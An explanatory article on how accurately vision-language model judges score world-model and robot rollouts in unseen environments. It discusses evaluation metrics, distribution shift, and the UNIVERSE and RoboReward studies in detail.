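# How reliable are vision-language judges in unseen environments and on rollouts of different quality?

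## What is a vision-language judge of rollouts, and what can change around it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text as input and outputs text. A VLM judge is a VLM used as an evaluator. It receives frames and a question about them, and researchers treat its answer as a verdict or a score. Many researchers now use VLM judges on rollouts, which are sequences of frames showing what followed from a series of actions. Some rollouts are recordings, such as a video of a robot arm trying to pick up a can. Others come from a world model, a generative model that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions.

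Researchers usually check a judge on one set of videos and then use it on another. The second set may show a new environment or have better or worse picture quality, so a judge that answers well on the first set may not answer well on the second.

### One clip, one command

Microsoft's *Introducing Muse* presents a world model trained on 300×180-pixel images and controller actions from people playing *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox combat game. Suppose someone gives this model a few opening frames and the command "jump left". The model generates the next frame, adds it to its input, and repeats until it has a clip of, say, 14 frames. The clip can fail without looking bad. For example, the character might slide left with both feet on the ground, jump to the right, or turn into a different character in mid-air.

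A judge receives the frames of a rollout and a question such as "Does the character jump left?" In *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025) write the judge as a function E: (V, Q) → Â, where V is the sequence of frames, Q is the question and Â is the answer. They score the judge by comparing Â with a reference answer A.

The judge's accuracy is the share of its answers that are true of the clips. It is separate from the world model's score, which is the share of generated clips that obey their commands. If the character slides when the command was to jump and the judge answers "no", the judge's answer is correct even though the world model failed.

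### Pixel metrics, Fréchet distance and human raters

The simplest alternative to a judge is to compare the generated clip with a recording of the same actions, pixel by pixel. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between matching pixels. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) defend this measure for robot video in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, arguing that once the actions are fixed, there should be little uncertainty about what comes next, so a perfect simulation would look exactly like the recording. They also asked people whether each of 128 generated robot clips looked the same as the real one. The raters considered every clip with an MSE below 0.02 a good simulation. Over all the clips, however, the correlation between MSE and the human ratings was only 0.398, and two more elaborate pixel-based measures did about as well (0.388 and 0.415). So a very low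 MSE suggests a good simulation, but a higher one is hard to interpret. A camera that drifts by a few pixels changes every edge in the picture, while a small character who fails to jump changes very little of it. Often there is also no recording to compare against, because nobody played those actions from that starting frame.

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) needs no matching recording. A pretrained video network turns every real and every generated video into a list of numbers, its features. The evaluator then fits one Gaussian distribution to the real features, with mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and another to the generated features, with μ_g and Σ_g, and computes

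$$\mathrm{FVD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

This formula does not include the commands. If a generator jumped right for every "jump left" and left for every "jump right", in a test with equal numbers of both, the set of videos as a whole would look the same as before, and its FVD would not change. FVD also describes whole sets of videos, so it can't be used to judge a single clip. Lee and Kim (2026) show in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that the image version of the distance can get worse while individual pictures improve, as happened when one image generator used extra sampling steps.

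FVD also measures motion poorly. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped all the frames of each video in the same way and got a distance of 317.10. When they warped each frame differently and slightly more mildly, the picture became visibly unstable, but the distance improved to 310.52. They trace the problem to the usual feature network, which learned to classify human actions and could often do so from objects alone, such as recognising "playing saxophone" from a saxophone in the frame. Features from a self-supervised network reduce this bias but still do not take the command into account.

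*WildWorld* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much such measures can miss. It compares five video models on clips from the game *Monster Hunter: Wilds*. All five scored 95% or more on two standard automatic measures, one for smoothness of motion and one for its amount. But the generated character did what the character in the original clip had done in 54% to 93% of action segments, depending on the model.

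People can see whether a character jumped, and researchers still check every other measure against human ratings. But world models produce so many rollouts that rating them all by hand is hard. Researchers now use these models to test robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, as Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose in *WorldGym*. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports one such test with three policies, five world models, 17 tasks, ten starting frames per task and three attempts from each frame, or 7,650 rollouts for a single comparison. Public systems such as Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generate worlds that users explore in real time, so they produce new footage for as long as anyone keeps playing.

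### Prompted judges and tuned judges

An untuned judge is a general-purpose VLM with a prompt. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, uses InternVL3-78B. The judge receives 16 evenly spaced frames and the task instruction in a single call, without a recording of the real outcome, and returns one yes-or-no verdict for the whole video. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* uses Claude Opus 5.5 in the same role, with only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout. Those frames may be enough to show whether a cup ended up on a plate, but the judge would miss a jump that began and ended between two of them.

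A fine-tuned judge starts from the same sort of base model, but its developers train it further on example clips with questions and correct answers. UNIVERSE, the judge of Hendriksen and colleagues, uses the three-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 as its base model. Given one frame and no tuning, PaliGemma 2 correctly answered about 45% of yes-or-no questions about actions, where guessing would give 50%. Tuning one small component raised the figure to 84%. *WorldReward*, a judge for videos from camera-controlled world models, was trained partly on the verdicts of larger closed VLMs. *WorldReward* (2026) reports that the judge agreed with people more often than those VLMs did.

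This doesn't show that an untuned judge must be poor, since PaliGemma 2 is a small model and old by current standards. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only detailed prompts, without tuning it, and it matched human judgments on 85% of action segments. Its task was easier in one respect, because it saw the real clip next to the generated one. The comparison also left out the roughly 5% of segments on which the human raters disagreed.

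When a judge is tuned on examples from one environment, every other environment is unseen. Tuning therefore raises the question of how reliable the judge is in unseen environments, which prompting mostly avoids. Nobody can cleanly separate seen from unseen environments for an untuned judge, because its pretraining data may include footage of almost anything.

### Three forms of distribution shift

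Distribution shift is a difference between the data a judge was trained on and the data it is used on. Let x be a clip together with its question, and y the correct answer. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three forms of shift by which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

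Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x), the right answer for any given input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In the game clip, the map might change from a garden to snow. The right answer for a jump would stay the same, but the judge may have relied on something that was only true in the garden. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars that was trained on images from a game engine. It did very well on other images from the engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

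Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each correct answer occurs, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. The textbook's example is a disease that becomes more common without any change in its symptoms. A world model that used to follow half of its "jump left" commands and now follows nine in ten would produce label shift, provided that its successful and failed jumps each look the same as before.

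Concept shift means that the correct answer for the same input changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same bottle depends on the region. In the game, one team of raters might count any hop as a jump to the left, while another might require the character to land to the left of where it started, so the same clip can have different correct answers.

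Concept shift is also the hardest form to notice. Dive into Deep Learning considers the extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, and points out that unlabelled pictures could never reveal the switch. Likewise, someone with thousands of clips from a new environment but no human answers for them cannot rule out that the judge is applying the wrong standard there.

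### Four changes that occur in practice

Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. A new environment, such as another map, kitchen or game, mostly brings covariate shift, but it can also bring label shift if the generator handles it better or worse than the old one. An environment is "unseen" if it is absent from the judge's tuning data, even if the generator was trained on it. UNIVERSE was tuned on one *Bleeding Edge* map and tested with questions about six others, while the larger of the two world models it judged was trained on a range of maps.

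A new generator can change the resolution, the typical glitches and the share of commands obeyed all at once, even when the map stays the same. Sharpness, coherence and faithfulness to the command don't always improve together, so a single scale of better or worse rollout quality can hide these differences. Of the five models that Li and colleagues compared, the one that followed actions best, at 93%, also had the lowest image-quality score.

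The video can also change from real to generated. Quevedo and colleagues checked their judge, an untuned GPT-4o, on recordings from a real robot and from a conventional simulator, where they knew which attempts had succeeded. They then used it on clips from their world model, which sometimes contain events that no camera has recorded, such as an orange that disappears during the attempt to move it. Whether a task counts as done when its object has vanished is partly a matter of convention, so generated video can introduce some concept shift as well as unfamiliar images. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robots inside a world model, adds a note to the judge's prompt that a video model generated the frames and that they may contain artifacts. Even with such a note, the judge's accuracy on these frames still needs checking.

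The format of the question can also change. A judge shown the same 14 frames may be asked a binary question ("Does the character jump left?"), a multiple-choice question ("Which of these actions does the character perform?") or an open-ended question ("What does the character do?"), and it can be good at one format and poor at another. What the question is about can change too. *WorldReward* gives separate judgments on whether the video follows the commanded action, on appearance and on motion. A judge that agrees well with people on appearance may not agree well with them on action.

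### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Plain accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. If 80 of 100 clips show the commanded jump, a judge that always answers "yes" scores 80%. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) gives this as one reason to distrust aggregate accuracy, since a judge can look stable simply by defaulting to one verdict.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity, the share of true successes that the judge labels correctly, and specificity, the same share for true failures. The judge that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. If another judge correctly labels 68 of the 80 successes (85%) and 14 of the 20 failures (70%), its accuracy is 82%, barely above the first judge's 80%, but its balanced accuracy is 77.5%. If the mix changes to 20 successes and 80 failures and this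 second judge keeps the same two rates, it labels 17 + 56 = 73 clips correctly. Its accuracy falls by nine points to 73%, while its balanced accuracy stays at 77.5%.

For open-ended answers, graded accuracy gives half credit for partly correct answers and excludes questions that can't be answered from the clip. With 12 correct answers, 4 partly correct answers, 2 wrong answers and 2 unanswerable questions, it is (12 + 2) / 18, or 78%. All of these figures are meaningful only if the reference answers are reliable. When human raters supply those answers, researchers also report how much the raters agree, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement due to chance.

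Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. If three successes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.3, the success scores higher in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the successes in a new environment score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 and the failures 0.20 and 0.10, the AUROC is 1, but a user who still accepts only scores above 0.5 will reject every success.

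A judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The usual calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 45 are right (75%), a gap of 15 points. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and 26 are right (65%), a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. This error matters most to a user who accepts confident verdicts automatically and sends the rest to people, because in this example a quarter of the verdicts at 90% confidence are wrong. A judge that returns only "yes" or "no" gives no probability. Calling it several times and taking the fraction of "yes" answers gives a rough substitute, though three calls can produce only four values.

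## How is a judge tuned to one environment and tested on others?

Hendriksen and colleagues tuned UNIVERSE on the *Bleeding Edge* map Skygarden. How they tuned it matters for the tests on the six other maps, because the training determined how much the judge could learn about Skygarden itself, rather than about jumps and characters on any map.

### Questions made from controller logs

Ninja Theory, which made this game for two teams of four, worked with the researchers on the data. Each recorded session has a video at 60 frames per second, a log of the player's controller inputs, and metadata such as the characters in play. The researchers removed corrupted and inactive sessions, aligned the video, log and metadata using the game's timestamps, and cut the sessions into non-overlapping clips of 14 frames. At 60 frames per second, a clip would last under a quarter of a second, which seems short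 for telling a jump up from a jump down. The researchers may have reduced the frame rate first, but they don't report one for the clips.

A program labelled the clips without human help. It took the action from the controller log and the character from the metadata, put both into a short description, and generated questions from it. The possible answers are eight actions (evading forwards, backwards, left or right; jumping up, down or level; mounting a hoverboard) and 13 characters.

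Each clip has six questions, in binary, multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Half test action recognition, or what the character is doing, and half test character recognition, or who the character is. For a clip of a character named Gizmo getting on a hoverboard, one question might ask whether the character is Gizmo. The multiple-choice action question lists all eight actions. The program also writes binary questions with a wrong action or name, so the right answer is sometimes "no". The 32,453 training clips yield 194,718 questions. The researchers kept another 8,113 Skygarden clips, with 48,678 questions, for validation.

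Labels of this kind take little effort to produce, and for real gameplay they should mostly be right. But the log records what the player pressed, so if a wall stops the character, the label could be "evading left" while the frames show no movement.

A more important limit for a judge of world models is that the training clips contain none of the failures that a world model produces, such as a character sliding when it should jump or turning into someone else in mid-air. The game engine rendered every action correctly, so a "no" in the training data only means that the question named a different action or character.

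### One trainable layer

The base model, PaliGemma 2 3B, has three parts. A vision encoder with about 400 million parameters divides a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 1,152 numbers. The projector, a single linear layer, converts each list into a new list of 2,304 numbers, the format the language decoder uses for each token (a word or part of a word). The decoder, a Gemma 2 model with about two billion parameters, processes the converted patches together with the question and generates the answer one token at a time.

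UNIVERSE takes eight of the 14 frames, spaced evenly, so 2,048 converted patches precede each question. Training changes only the projector, which has about 2.66 million parameters (a 1,152 × 2,304 weight matrix plus 2,304 offsets), less than 0.1% of the model.

In training, the model receives the frames V, the question Q and the correct answer, split into tokens a₁ to a_T. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid V, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

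If the correct answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. The loss would be zero if both probabilities were 1. It includes no terms for the frames or the question. Backpropagation through the frozen decoder determines how each projector weight should change to make the correct answer more probable.

This loss trains the model to name what a clip shows. It does not measure whether a rollout is good or bad, so grading a world model still requires comparing the judge's answer with the command.

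The final recipe takes little compute, but finding it took far more. Hendriksen and colleagues report in the abstract of a NeurIPS 2025 workshop version that their experiments used over 5,154 GPU-days. Most of that time went into comparing alternatives.

### Untuned models

The untuned PaliGemma 2 scored 45% on yes-or-no action questions with one frame and only 48% with eight. It scored 7% on multiple-choice and 15% on open-ended questions about actions, measured by ROUGE, a word-overlap score that gives some credit for partly matching answers. It scored almost zero when it had to name the game's characters, probably because their names were rare in its training data.

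Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose VLMs lack the knowledge the task requires, but some of the failure was probably due to formatting. VideoLLaMA3 7B, a model made for video, scored 45% on yes-or-no action questions with one frame but only 15% with eight. Guessing would score about 50%, so the shortfall almost certainly comes from answers in the wrong form, such as a whole sentence where the scoring expected one word.

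The researchers also tried CLIP, an older type of model that picks whichever label from a list best matches a picture, so it cannot give a malformed answer. With eight frames, one version of CLIP chose the right action for 57% of clips, a fair result for a model with no training on the game. Always naming the most common action would have scored 35.5%. Three other versions scored between 18% and 36%, and none identified characters much more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

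### Tuning different parts of the model

To find out which part to train, the researchers tuned the parts of PaliGemma 2 individually and in combination, training separately for each task and question format. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on real Skygarden clips after one pass through the training data.

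| Part tuned | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Character, binary | Character, multiple-choice | Character, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | 84.0 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Vision encoder | 83.7 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Language decoder | 50.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 50.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Vision encoder and projector | 73.5 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 60.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
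| Projector and decoder | 74.5 | 13.1 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Vision encoder and decoder | 75.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 50.0 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| All three | 74.4 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| LoRA | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's main text describes these as eight-frame models, but the appendix labels them as one-frame models, and the projector's scores are identical to its one-frame scores in another experiment. The table therefore almost certainly shows one-frame results for each choice.

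Tuning only the language decoder apparently produced a model that named the same action for every clip. It scored 13.13% on actions in both formats, with no variation between runs, and three combinations that included the decoder also scored exactly 13.13% on multiple-choice questions. Models that used the pictures at all would be unlikely to have scores that match to two decimal places. The 50% score on yes-or-no questions is also what a model would get by always giving the same answer when half the correct answers are "yes".

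The collapse did not affect character naming, where decoder-only tuning reached about 99%. The untouched encoder and projector therefore already passed on enough detail to tell 13 characters apart.

Tuning the decoder may still work for actions, despite the results in the table. A model with all three parts free could match the projector-only model by leaving the other two parts unchanged, so its lower scores must come from how the training went, not a lack of capacity. The researchers used the same peak learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, in all these experiments, and a rate that suits a small linear layer may be too high for a pretrained decoder.

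The LoRA results look even less like a fair test. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)AB, where A and B are small trained matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. The tuned model scored 44.66% on binary action questions, compared with 44.69% for the untuned model given one frame. On binary character questions, the scores were 48.76% and 48.58%. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 barely changed the results. Scores this close to the untuned model's suggest that the added matrices hardly changed the model or were not active during the test. This is a simpler explanation than the one Hendriksen and colleagues infer, which is that LoRA cannot capture the fine detail the task needs.

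The evidence for the projector is better because its training clearly worked. Tuning the vision encoder gave slightly higher accuracy on open-ended action questions, 66.0% against 61.7%, but required updating 400 million parameters, so the researchers chose the projector.

Tuning only the projector may help the judge on other maps. The projector is a single linear layer that treats every patch of every frame alike, so it has little capacity to memorise Skygarden's scenery, and the vision encoder keeps everything it learned in its much broader pretraining. This is a guess, because the researchers tested only the final, projector-tuned judge on other maps and didn't compare it there with an encoder-tuned one.

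### Why the choice of frames matters

A character's identity is visible in almost any frame, and the models learned to recognise it quickly. After an eighth of one pass through the data, or about 4,000 examples, projector-tuned models named the right character about 97% of the time. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions reached 98% after a fifth of a pass.

Actions were harder, mostly because a single frame doesn't show what happens over time. With one frame, more training raised multiple-choice accuracy only from 61.4% after one pass to 62.9% after ten. With the first eight frames of the clip, accuracy was 88.9% after one pass, and training for ten passes raised it by less than two points.

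The position of the frames in the clip also mattered. Hendriksen and colleagues compared the first n frames with n frames spaced evenly over the whole clip. The figures below are for multiple-choice action questions, again after one pass.

| Number of frames | First frames | Evenly spaced frames |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 90.7% |

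With two frames, even spacing added more than 18 points. The gain was about 17 points on open-ended questions (from 65.4% to 82.7%) and six on binary ones (from 84.4% to 90.5%). Two neighbouring frames at the start of a jump look nearly the same, and neither shows whether the character lands on a higher or lower platform. Three evenly spaced frames did as well as the first eight, which cover little more than half the clip.

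The improvement was small beyond three or four evenly spaced frames. UNIVERSE uses eight, which gives it some protection against missing a short event. Three frames were nearly enough for a 14-frame clip containing one labelled action, but this may not hold for prompted judges that receive only a few frames of a much longer rollout.

### Accuracy on real Skygarden gameplay

The models described so far each handled one kind of question, but UNIVERSE handles all six. In its training data, 80% of the questions concern actions and 20% concern characters. Within each task, 80% are open-ended, 15% binary and 5% multiple-choice. The researchers chose this mix of formats by search because it strongly affects which formats the judge answers well.

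After four passes, the judge gave exactly the right answer to these shares of questions about the validation clips:

| Task | Binary | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recognition | 93.0% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Character recognition | 94.2% | 97.1% | 97.9% |

Even on real footage of the environment it was tuned on, UNIVERSE got about one in nine multiple-choice action questions wrong. Its accuracy was still far above the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight actions, or the 35.5% from always naming the most common one.

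Hendriksen and colleagues report that UNIVERSE beats all the specialised models on actions. However, the scores indicate that the specialised models were given one frame while UNIVERSE had eight, which would make the comparison uneven. A fairer comparison is with a projector from their frame experiment that was tuned only on action questions, with eight evenly spaced frames and a single pass. It scored 94.6%, 90.7% and 90.3% on the three formats. UNIVERSE scores up to two points lower on actions, and between one and five points below the specialised projectors on characters. These losses are modest given that one model replaces six.

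The validation figures may be slightly optimistic for two reasons. The researchers chose their training recipe by its accuracy on validation clips and describe no separate test set, so some of their choices may suit those particular clips. They also don't state whether clips from the same match could appear in both the training and validation data. If so, the judge may have trained on footage of the same character in the same costume from a few seconds earlier in the match, which would especially help it recognize characters. These problems are unlikely to explain accuracies near 90%, but they mean the figures measure accuracy on Skygarden footage very similar to the training data.

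### The human study

Generated video has no game engine records to supply the answers, so the researchers needed people to provide them. They took rollouts from two versions of WHAM, the model family that includes Microsoft's Muse. Both versions convert frames and controller inputs into discrete tokens and predict the next token, without using any text.

WHAM-140M has 140 million parameters, trained for 100,000 steps on Skygarden alone, and generates frames of 128×128 pixels. WHAM-1.6B has 1.6 billion parameters, trained for 200,000 steps on Skygarden and six other maps, and generates frames of 300×180 pixels. The study pairs WHAM-140M with Skygarden and WHAM-1.6B with each of the seven maps, which gives eight pairs in total.

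The researchers did not test the judge on real recordings from the six other maps. Such a test could have taken its labels from controller logs, as on Skygarden, and might have covered thousands of clips without human rating. All of the study's evidence about unseen maps comes from generated video.

Each rollout began with one second of real gameplay. The world model then generated ten more seconds while following a sequence of held-out controller inputs, and the researchers split the result into 14-frame segments. They generated 656 rollouts, 82 for each pair, and used 30 per pair after filtering. The judge answered six questions about each of these 240 rollouts, for a total of 1,440 answers. Each combination of map, task and format is scored on at most 30 answers, so a single answer changes its score by more than three points.

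The filter removed rollouts in which no character was visible, the characters stood still, something blocked the view, or the footage came from an uninformative early stretch. It also removed sequences with more than four characters, because raters might not know which one a question referred to. This made the clips easier to rate and the ratings more dependable, but the study therefore tested the judge on clearer clips than a world model normally produces. Some of the discarded clips may have been the generator's worst failures. For example, the rule against stationary characters would have excluded a clip in which a character froze when the command was to jump, a failure that a user would want the judge to catch.

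For each question, UNIVERSE produced five answers by greedy decoding, and the researchers took the most frequent one, or a random one if all five differed. This step should add nothing, because greedy decoding always selects the most probable next token. The same frames and question therefore lead to the same answer every time, apart from rare numerical differences between runs. If the answers varied noticeably, the decoding was not greedy. Agreement among the five answers is also not evidence that the judge was confident.

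Some of the researchers, who knew the game well, rated each of the judge's answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or unclear. They saw the clip, the six questions and the judge's answers on a slide, and had example videos of the actions and characters for reference. Two people rated every answer independently. A third, more experienced rater decided the cases in which they disagreed or either chose "unclear".

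The rating in the human study was mostly more lenient than the scoring of real gameplay. On real gameplay, an answer had to match the label from the log exactly. In the human study, raters gave half credit for minor errors and were told to accept an answer that fitted any plausible interpretation of the clip. They also saw the judge's answer before giving a verdict, and did not have to write down an answer of their own. A judge with the same skill in both settings could therefore score somewhat higher in the human study than on the validation clips, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

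## Does accuracy hold in environments the judge has not seen?

On average, UNIVERSE did almost as well on the six unseen *Bleeding Edge* maps as on Skygarden. The table shows UNIVERSE's graded accuracy, in percent, on rollouts from WHAM-1.6B, the larger of the two world models. Hendriksen and colleagues label the maps only by letter, and Skygarden is map A.

| Map | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Action, mean | Character, binary | Character, multiple-choice | Character, open-ended | Character, mean |
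|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Skygarden) | 98.3 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| B | 96.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 73.9 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| C | 96.7 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 99.9 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| D | 93.3 | 43.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| E | 80.0 | 76.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| F | 71.7 | 56.7 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.6 |
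| G | 68.3 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 66.1 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Mean of B to G | 84.4 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Scores of 99.8 and 99.9 almost certainly mean that every answer was right, since no cell has more than 30 answers.

Character recognition was slightly better on the unseen maps than on Skygarden. Average accuracy on action recognition fell from 75.0% to 73.5%, because a 14-point drop on binary questions outweighed gains of about seven points on multiple-choice questions and about three on open-ended questions.

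Accuracy fell most on map G. On Skygarden, the judge apparently got 29 yes-or-no action questions right and one partly right. On map G it got 20 right, one partly right and nine wrong. Yet it scored 80% on open-ended questions about what the character was doing in the same map G clips. A judge that can name an action should also be able to confirm or deny it, so the problem may lie in how UNIVERSE handles yes-or-no questions rather than in what it can see. If it leans towards "yes", it would lose accuracy on any map where more of the correct answers are "no". The published results don't separate "yes" answers from "no" answers, so this is a guess. The raters' leniency towards ambiguous clips may also have raised the open-ended score.

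The multiple-choice score on Skygarden is also odd. On real Skygarden gameplay, UNIVERSE did about equally well on multiple-choice and open-ended action questions. On generated Skygarden clips, it scored 23 points lower when the question listed the eight possible answers. This low score makes the other maps look better. Without the multiple-choice questions, mean action accuracy would be lower on the other maps (81.1%) than on Skygarden (86.7%). Chance could account for some of these differences because each cell has so few answers, as a later section discusses.

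### A new map in the same game

Moving from Skygarden to another map is a narrow shift. The 13 characters, their costumes and animations, and the eight actions the judge chooses among all stay the same. The generator, WHAM-1.6B, had also trained on all seven maps.

Unseen environments differ in both scenery and terrain. Terrain matters for three of the eight actions, because jumping up, jumping down and jumping on level ground differ only in where the character lands. A judge that had learned what Skygarden's platforms look like could misread a ledge on another map. Breaking accuracy down by action and map would test this, but Hendriksen and colleagues report only the totals.

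The world model may also generate some maps better than others. The two raters agreed least on map G, which suggests that its clips were harder for people to interpret too. UNIVERSE's lower score there could come from the clips, the judge's unfamiliarity with the map, or both.

### Early work on robots

In robotics, a new environment usually brings several changes at once. Moving to another lab, for example, can change the robot arm, the camera angle, the objects and the task.

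*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to study whether a VLM judge stays accurate in unseen environments. They framed success detection as a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and called the approach SuccessVQA. They fine-tuned Flamingo, an early VLM with three billion parameters, separately for a simulated household, a real robot arm and first-person videos of people.

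Du and colleagues tested the judge in the household on instructions absent from its training data. With the robot arm, they kept the task the same but moved the camera or added distracting objects. The tuned Flamingo beat specially designed success detectors under both kinds of change, although unseen videos of people remained difficult. They attribute the advantage to Flamingo's broad pretraining. Because they compared different kinds of model, their results don't show whether tuning a VLM in one environment makes it a better judge in another. That would require comparing a tuned judge with its own base model.

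### RoboReward: new tasks in familiar labs

Most robot recordings show successes, because researchers collected them to teach robots what to do. A judge tuned only on successes could learn to approve everything. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to make failure examples from recordings of successes.

The first, counterfactual relabelling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove earns the top score of 5 if the instruction was to do that. The same video shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans a different failure for each score from 1 to 4. A small text model then writes an instruction for each failure, and GPT-5 mini checks the results and rejects inconsistent sets.

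The second, negative clipping, keeps the instruction and ends the video early, perhaps after the robot lifts the pepper but before it reaches the pot.

Lee and colleagues combined these examples with RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts that people scored for progress. They fine-tuned the 4B and 8B Qwen3-VL models on 45,072 examples to produce two judges, RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between a judge's score and the correct one on the five-point scale.

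Removing the artificial failures (relabelled or clipped videos) from the training data raised the 4B judge's error from 0.845 to 1.450, well above the untuned base model's 1.032. In that reduced training set, every video from outside RoboArena had a score of 5, so a judge could do well in training by recognising where a video came from. Training with relabelled but not clipped videos gave an error of 1.075, still no better than the base model.

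These gains depend partly on how Lee and colleagues built the test. Many test examples come from the same relabelling and clipping process, though a person checked each label. The three versions of the 4B judge had almost the same error, between 0.797 and 0.813, on RoboArena's real attempts, which include both successes and failures.

The test also doesn't measure how well the judge generalises to new robots or labs, despite the variety of robots it includes. Lee and colleagues split the data by task description, so the judge had not trained on the test instructions. But all 23 datasets in the test also supplied training examples, so their robots and labs were familiar. The next table shows nine of these datasets, ordered by number of training examples, with the errors of the tuned 8B judge and its base model. The last column gives the lowest and highest errors among all 22 models tested,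 most of them untuned.

| Dataset | Robot | Training examples | RoboReward 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | Range over 22 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Franka | 7,337 | 0.768 | 0.847 | 0.768–1.830 |
| Freiburg Franka Play | Franka | 2,856 | 0.473 | 1.385 | 0.473–1.714 |
| UCSD Pick Place | xArm | 2,384 | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0.100–1.430 |
| UCSD Kitchen | xArm | 393 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.705–1.716 |
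| Tokyo PR2 Tabletop | PR2 | 293 | 0.452 | 0.822 | 0.411–1.548 |
| DLR Wheelchair | DLR EDAN | 168 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.158–1.895 |
| Austin VIOLA | Franka | 167 | 1.200 | 0.700 | 0.100–2.733 |
| UTokyo Bimanual | two xArms | 161 | 1.394 | 1.085 | 1.000–2.141 |
| LSMO | Cobotta | 97 | 0.493 | 1.423 | 0.465–1.746 |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error of the 22 models, at 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 1.607 for the worst model. Tuning reduced the 8B model's error on 19 of the 23 datasets, left it unchanged on one and increased it on three.

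The benefit seems to depend on how much data from each lab the judge had trained on. Results improved on all 17 datasets with more than 400 training examples. On the six smaller ones, two results improved, one stayed the same and three got worse. The test sets for these six contain only 19 to 95 examples each, so some of the changes may be chance. The two largest declines, on Austin VIOLA and UTokyo Bimanual, also occurred with the 4B judge, whose error on VIOLA rose from 0.600 to 1.933. Tuning on data from many labs can therefore make a judge worse in a lab that supplied only a small share of the data.

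Untuned models varied just as widely. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all on one Berkeley dataset (0.395), but its error on a Korean dataset of pushing tasks was 1.491. Nobody had tuned it on data from any of these labs, so a large difference in error between two environments doesn't by itself show that tuning has failed to transfer.

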